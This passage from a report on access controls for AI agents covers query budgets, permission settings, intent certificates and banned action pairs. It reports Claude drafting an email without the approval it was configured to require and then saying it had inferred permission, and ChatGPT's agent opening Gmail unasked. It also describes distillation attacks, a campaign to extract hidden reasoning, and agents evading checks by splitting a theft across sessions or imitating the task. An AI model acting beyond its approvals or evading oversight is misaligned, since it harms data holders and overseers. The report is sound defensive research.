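| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action | Until changed | The user, or sometimes a language model |
| Claude Cowork | Access to chosen folders | As long as the session existed, even if reopened later | The user |
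| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | That action only | The user |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |
| Codex | Review by the user or by a language model | The session, unless switched off | Whichever the user had chosen |

Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking the user, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". A log entry marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users could turn off this automatic approval only by blocking the tool.

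Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, didn't carry folder permissions over to new sessions, so they seemed to work much like permissions granted for a single task. But an old session kept its permissions when the user reopened it, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw them within the app. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for that.

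These findings come from using the products, because outsiders can't inspect their internal workings. The companies may have changed the products since then. None of the settings that Michael and Roesner describe limits how many messages or files an agent may read.

They didn't study how people respond to the prompts, but they cite earlier research showing that people who see too many requests start granting more than they should, which supports Silverlock's warning about constant approvals.

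### Missing rates and unreported successes

A count of the organisations that give agents standing access (access that stays in place between tasks) would help, but claims about this often come from companies that sell a remedy. In Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days*, Kelly Herrell, head of the data security company Nol8, says almost no organisation can specify what an agent should see in a particular interaction, but cites no survey or count. The interview is more useful on where the risk lies. Herrell names support tickets as a surprising store of live credentials, which fits what Cloudflare found.

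Khan's catalogue doesn't show how often agents exceed their budgets, because Khan searched for overruns and didn't know how many agents had run without one. The reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users also grew. In a separate check, Khan picked 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget complaints, and found relevant reports in 12. The problem is therefore probably not confined to a few badly written tools, but the check doesn't show how often any one agent exceeds its budget.

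Khan also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. The search method makes this result almost certain, because people rarely file a fault report about an agent that stopped at its cap. Disclosures have the same bias, since a company has little reason to publish a timeline of a token theft if the token's permissions were too narrow to be useful to the thief.

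Gateway logs record refusals, so they could fill part of the gap. But a refusal doesn't prove that the limit prevented harm, because FactGate also refused requests during legitimate work. Comparing the organisations that used Drift would be more informative. If some had given the chatbot narrower permissions than others, the difference in losses would give a direct estimate of how much the scope of permissions matters, but the organisations would have to publish both their settings and their losses.

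## How limits should differ for hostile requesters and agents with unclear goals

A data holder has to set limits without knowing how often agents misuse their access, because the public record consists mostly of failures. Limits strict enough to stop a thief would make the expenses agent nearly useless, while limits generous enough for an accountant closing the year's books would also suit the thief. The right limit therefore depends on what the data holder knows about the requester. If it assumes the requester is hostile, it only has to decide how much loss it can bear, but if an agent's goals are unclear, it also has to consider what the agent's work is worth.

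### Budgets for hostile requesters

An adversarial requester will use its whole budget on the most damaging queries, so the data holder should assume that every query does that much damage. The data holder usually can't avoid answering such a requester, because the requester has a valid login and looks like everyone else in a group that the data holder has to serve.

Suppose the company decides it could cope with the theft of 500 home addresses. If one thief could control ten accounts, each account can have a budget of 50 addresses. But if one thief could control 20,000 accounts, even a budget of one address per account would let the thief copy the whole staff table.

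Companies that sell access to AI models face requesters on this scale. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but some copy a competitor's model without permission. The copiers want the model's abilities rather than a table of salaries, but they use a similar method, sending huge numbers of requests that each look ordinary on their own.

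Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total reported in February for the other three companies combined. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

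Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little each account had to do:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent only one request every 100 seconds. The company's limit of 5 requests a second would allow each account about 500 times that rate. A daily cap low enough to stop Xiaomi's accounts would stop most legitimate users too.

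Anthropic made these counts itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But the conclusion about per-account limits holds even if the counts are only roughly right and Anthropic misidentified who was responsible.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That seems harmless on its own, but it is suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and matching timing also connected the accounts.

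If the data holder can make these connections, it can give all the connected accounts one budget, but it will miss some connections. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A shared budget can also affect unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, so a single budget for that network would have cut off those customers too. Even one account can represent many people. Anthropic found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

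The company could cap the total number of records released from the table each day, which wouldn't require linking accounts to one another. If it released at most 200 home addresses a day to all requesters combined, a thief with 20,000 accounts would need at least 100 days to copy the table. But the thief could also use up the allowance every morning and leave none for the payroll team. A cap like this is best for data that people seldom need in bulk. Anthropic describes no such cap, so the case for it rests on arithmetic.

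Hostile requesters also look for the weakest limit. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Similarly, a strict query limit at a company's gateway does little to protect the staff table if a forgotten test server holds a copy.

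### Weighing an opaque agent's usefulness against its risk

Treating the expenses agent as hostile would lose most of its benefit. Suppose instead that the nth query of a task brings 12/n units of benefit if the agent is sound and does 6 units of harm if it is hostile. The first query then brings 12 units of benefit, the second 6 and the third 4. These numbers are invented, but the falling benefit is realistic. In the bicycle factory test by Dragic and colleagues, raising the cap above 30 tool calls brought no measurable improvement.

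If p is the chance that the agent is hostile, the nth query is worth allowing as long as

(1 − p) × 12/n ≥ 6p,

which is the same as

n ≤ 2(1 − p)/p.

At a 10% chance of hostility, the limit is 18 queries, because the expected benefit of the 18th query (0.9 × 12/18 = 0.6) equals its expected harm (0.1 × 6 = 0.6). At a 50% chance, the limit is 2 queries.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds that the agent is sound, so in this example the budget is twice the odds. At a 1% chance of hostility, the budget is 198, close to the company's actual budget of 200. At a 10% chance, the budget is 18, with an expected benefit of 38 and an expected cost of 11. Keeping the budget at 200 would raise the expected benefit to about 63 and the expected cost to 120.

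An opaque agent may also be mistaken without being hostile. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it is sound, a 20% chance that it is mistaken, and a 10% chance that it is hostile. If a mistaken agent does 1 unit of harm per query by reading data it doesn't need, the expected harm of each query rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected benefit falls to 8.4/n, and the limit drops from 18 to 10.

The answer changes if the harm arrives all at once. Under the strict rules that Dobkin and colleagues analyzed, with groups of 20 that share at most one person, 19 salary totals can't reveal anyone's exact pay, but the 20th might. Suppose that disclosure would cost 100, that the other queries do no harm, and that the company never allows more than 30 queries:

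| Chance that the agent is hostile | Best budget if each query costs 6 | Best budget if the 20th query costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 18 | 19 |
| 50% | 2 | 19 |
| 90% | 0 | 19 |

At a 10% chance of hostility, queries 20 to 30 together have an expected benefit of 4.8 and an expected harm of 10, so the company should stop at 19. Without the maximum of 30, it would have to allow at least 49 queries before the extra benefit made up for the harm, so a compromise of 25 or 40 would be worse than either 19 or a much higher budget. If the chance of hostility is below about 5%, the company should allow all 30.

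The right-hand column hardly depends on the agent's aims because, under those rules, 19 totals are safe whoever asks for them. However, fewer are safe if the requester already knows some salaries, and the data holder may not know whether it does. If the harm is equally likely to occur at any of the first 20 queries, each query adds 5 to the expected harm, and the best budget for an agent with a 50% chance of being hostile is again 2.

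If the first query can do all the harm, as with the note about the oncology clinic, no query budget helps, and access has to be decided when read permissions are set.

### Estimating the chance of hostility

A data holder can't observe p directly and can only estimate it roughly from indirect evidence. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) tried to sort requests to agents into four kinds: legitimate, outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse of the agent for another purpose, and attacks. They used 887 examples involving 35 agents and measured accuracy with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The average was 45% when the classifier had the agent's raw setup and 79% when it had a structured profile of the agent's purpose and boundaries.

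Without the profile, the main problem was innocent requests outside the agent's job, where the score was only 8%, compared with 76% with the profile. So a data holder that writes down what an agent is for can judge its requests much better. But a score of 79% still leaves many errors, and the examples were synthetic, so real requests may be harder to classify.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a data holder can learn less about an agent's aims by reading its reasoning.

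An imperfect monitor can be useful if it is used to adjust the query budget rather than as the sole basis for decisions. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of hostile agents and 10% of sound ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of being hostile, a flag raises that chance to only 8.3%, because sound agents are much more common. In the first version of the example, the flag cuts the budget from 198 queries to 22, so the agent can still work but could do far less damage. If a hostile agent imitates a sound one so well that the monitor flags both equally often, a flag provides no information and the budget should stay at 198.

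Because p is hard to estimate, some designs try to depend on it as little as possible. They all must deal with hostile agents that imitate sound ones or wait patiently, and they all give up some useful work.

### Treating every agent as untrusted

AC4A, the permission system that represents an application's data as a tree, treats every agent as untrusted "regardless of its origin or intent". Sharma and Grossman support this approach with examples of agents that mean no harm. An agent asked to schedule a meeting might delete other calendar events to make room, and one asked to find a good flight might buy the ticket. Withholding permission to delete or buy stops both these agents and hostile ones. A hostile agent therefore gains nothing by posing as a well-meaning one, because AC4A doesn't distinguish between them.

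In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested a stricter system that also tracks an agent's earlier actions. It bans certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Each may be permitted alone, but once the agent has done one, the gateway blocks the other. The experiment inserted the attacker's call directly into each run after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could resist manipulation.

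The defence cut the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the kind of work, to zero. In a separate test on 1,054 recorded attacks, the banned pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm got through, because they needed only one permitted action. The list of pairs also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, about 40% of the data thefts succeeded.

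A patient agent can get around the ban on pairs by reading the salaries in one session and emailing them in the next, because its history resets between sessions. Of the 24 prohibited attack variants that Muruaga designed, this was the only one that worked. A permission without a budget has a similar weakness, because an agent that may read every March claim can copy them all slowly enough to avoid attention.

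Muruaga also measured the loss of useful work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower under the full system, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve risky actions. With approval, the loss varied widely by type of task. Completion of travel tasks hardly changed, while completion of office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%. A data holder that treats every agent as hostile imposes this loss on trustworthy agents too, though the protection may well be worth the loss for salary data.

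### Letting a stated purpose narrow access

Another approach uses a request's purpose only to remove access. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose issuing an intent certificate for each request. The certificate is a short-lived record of the kinds of action the request calls for, the data it concerns and any limits on amounts.

If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading and summarising. The gateway then hides the export tool, even though the agent's credential permits exports. An instruction in an attached document to export everything has no effect, because the gateway takes the purpose only from the user's own message. The certificate can never give the agent more access than its ordinary permissions allow.

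Under this last rule, a hostile user who falsely claims a broad purpose can avoid the narrowing but can't exceed the permissions the data holder already granted. Those permissions therefore still have to be strict enough to guard against hostile users.

Muruaga applies a similar rule to a purpose declared at the start of a session, except that the system lifts the ban on a pair of actions if the declared purpose explicitly covers both. An employee who has to send payslips to an outside payroll firm needs this exception, but someone who falsely declares the same task can then read salaries and email them out. Each action was already allowed, so the permissions haven't formally widened, but the false declaration has removed the rule that would have stopped the theft. The company should probably have someone other than the requester approve any purpose that lifts a ban.

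In Muruaga's experiment, checking actions against the declared purpose reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed or added data. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's task. If the task involves adding something to a calendar, for example, the system can't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. A hostile agent can therefore get past the check by imitating the task closely enough.

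Zhu and Wang tested their certificates with three open models. In 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for someone to review, and carried out none. In 24 of the 40, the certificate had missing or weak limits on the amount or the data. If a user asks for an entry of 23.50, such a certificate may record the request to create an entry but omit the amount, so the system would accept an entry of 2,350 as a draft.

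The models correctly recognised the kind of action a user wanted in 73% to 85% of requests, but correctly identified the data it concerned in only 18% to 58%. Identifying the data matters more for confidentiality, because reading one claim and reading all of them are the same kind of action on different data.

The system also became much less useful. It completed none of the 108 harmless trials directly. In 36 it produced a correct draft for someone to approve, and in 67 the model wrote a faulty tool call. A better model would presumably avoid many of the faulty calls, but people would still have to review the drafts. An attacker could keep adding plausible drafts until reviewers approve them without reading. When Zhu and Wang rescored the same trials with stricter rules for amounts and data, unsafe drafts fell to zero, but useful ones fell from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after seeing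 the failures, so the result is a plausible estimate, not a fresh test.

Certificates alone don't stop a requester who gathers data slowly over many requests. If an employee asks for a different department's salaries each day, each request can have a valid certificate. The data holder needs a single budget that applies across all of a requester's certificates.

### Raising limits with identification and a good record

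Wikimedia's tiers give higher limits to requesters who identify themselves, and its engineers proposed also considering requesters' past edits. Anthropic similarly concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Research on toxins can lead to painkillers or weapons, and Anthropic found that it couldn't reliably tell from technical requests which one a researcher intended.

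This approach preserves the most useful work for established requesters, but it also makes their identities worth stealing. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In another case, criminals used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A system that raised limits for a good record would have given the criminals the real customer's allowance.

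According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training. Because the requests were genuine, a monitor that looked for unnatural prompts would have flagged few of them.

An agent's record can help to identify careless or badly built agents, but it is much less useful for detecting a hostile agent that behaves well to get a larger budget. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being hostile, and a hostile agent would reveal its hostility in one task out of ten. After 20 clean tasks, the chance of hostility falls to about 1.3%, and the budget in the decision model rises from 18 queries to 148. But if a hostile agent would behave perfectly until it had a larger budget, the 20 clean tasks leave the chance at 10%, and the budget should stay at 18.

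The record may also stop applying if the developer replaces the model, its instructions or its tools. A data holder could treat the agent as new after each major change, but that would penalise developers for fixing faults.

In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, Silverlock uses "trust" to mean what a task can still do, not how reliable the agent seems. Good behaviour alone never adds access.

A good record may justify a higher rate limit without justifying a larger disclosure budget. If a reliable agent goes wrong after the company raises its limit from 5 requests a second to 50, the database may slow down until someone cuts the agent off. Raising its budget from 500 salaries to 20,000 risks more lasting harm, because the company can't take back the salaries that the agent reveals. A higher rate limit is safe only with a fixed disclosure budget, because otherwise it leaves less time to notice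 a theft. The intruder at Cloudflare needed little more than three minutes for the bulk export. This argument is based on the difference between the two harms, and none of these designs tests it.

### What to tell an agent when refusing a request

A sound agent works better if it knows why the gateway refused its request, so Zhu and Wang give each refusal a code. One code means the purpose was unclear, so the agent should ask the user. Another means the request exceeded the agent's certified limits, so the agent shouldn't send it again unchanged. Without an explanation, an agent may waste its budget on retries or try a more powerful tool.

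A hostile agent can use the same codes to find the limits of what the gateway allows, though it can learn a good deal without them. One lab that Anthropic investigated sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Vaguer refusals would hardly have helped, since the lab only needed to know whether each attempt had succeeded. A shared limit on failed attempts across all the lab's accounts might have stopped the search earlier.

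When a data holder refuses a request from an agent whose goals are unclear, it can give an explanation that depends only on the request and on published rules, such as "This task doesn't cover exports." An explanation such as "Only nine employees match" reveals something about the data, and a hostile requester could use such messages to work out one employee's salary. The data holder can keep the full reason in its own log.

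If the data holder already believes a requester is hostile, a uniform refusal is safer, because there is little useful work to protect. Mistaking a legitimate agent for a hostile one may also do only modest harm. The coding assistant in Wu's small FactGate pilot recovered from a bare refusal, though on an easy task. Neither Wu nor Zhu and Wang compared detailed refusals with bare ones, so the size of the trade-off is still a guess.

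### Shared budgets for copies of an agent

Copies of one agent may need a shared budget even if nobody is attacking. Suppose the company runs 100 copies of the expenses agent, each with a budget of 50 home addresses, and losing 1,000 addresses would be a disaster. At least 20 copies would have to be faulty to lose that many.

If each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, 20 will almost never fail together. If the copies share the same flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail, and they can then disclose 5,000 addresses. The average number of faulty copies is one in both cases, so a data holder that looks only at that number will miss the difference. A shared budget of 900 addresses prevents the disaster in both cases.

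Copies of a model have the same training, and they may all read the same planted instruction, so related failures seem likely. In Wu's pilot, the assistant responded to the refusal the same way in all nine runs. This is weak evidence that copies behave alike, and it doesn't show how often they make the same serious mistake.

Muruaga proves that a delegated agent's reach can't grow as it passes work on, partly because each helper inherits the amount its parent has already used. But the proof covers only a single line of delegation. If an agent has used 40 units of a budget of 100 and then starts ten helpers, each can inherit the 40 and still have 60 left, so together they can use 600. To prevent this, all the helpers must draw on one shared account, as in FactGate.

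A shared budget also lets one faulty copy use up the other copies' allowance, so each copy still needs its own limit. If each copy is limited to 50 addresses and the group to 900, one faulty copy can't use more than 6% of the total.

The data holder may not know which outside agents are copies. Moonshot's customers thought its Kimi model was answering them when some of the answers came from Claude. Two agents with different names can therefore run on the same model, and a budget shared by name would count them separately. A cap on the total data released from the table, across all agents, avoids this problem.
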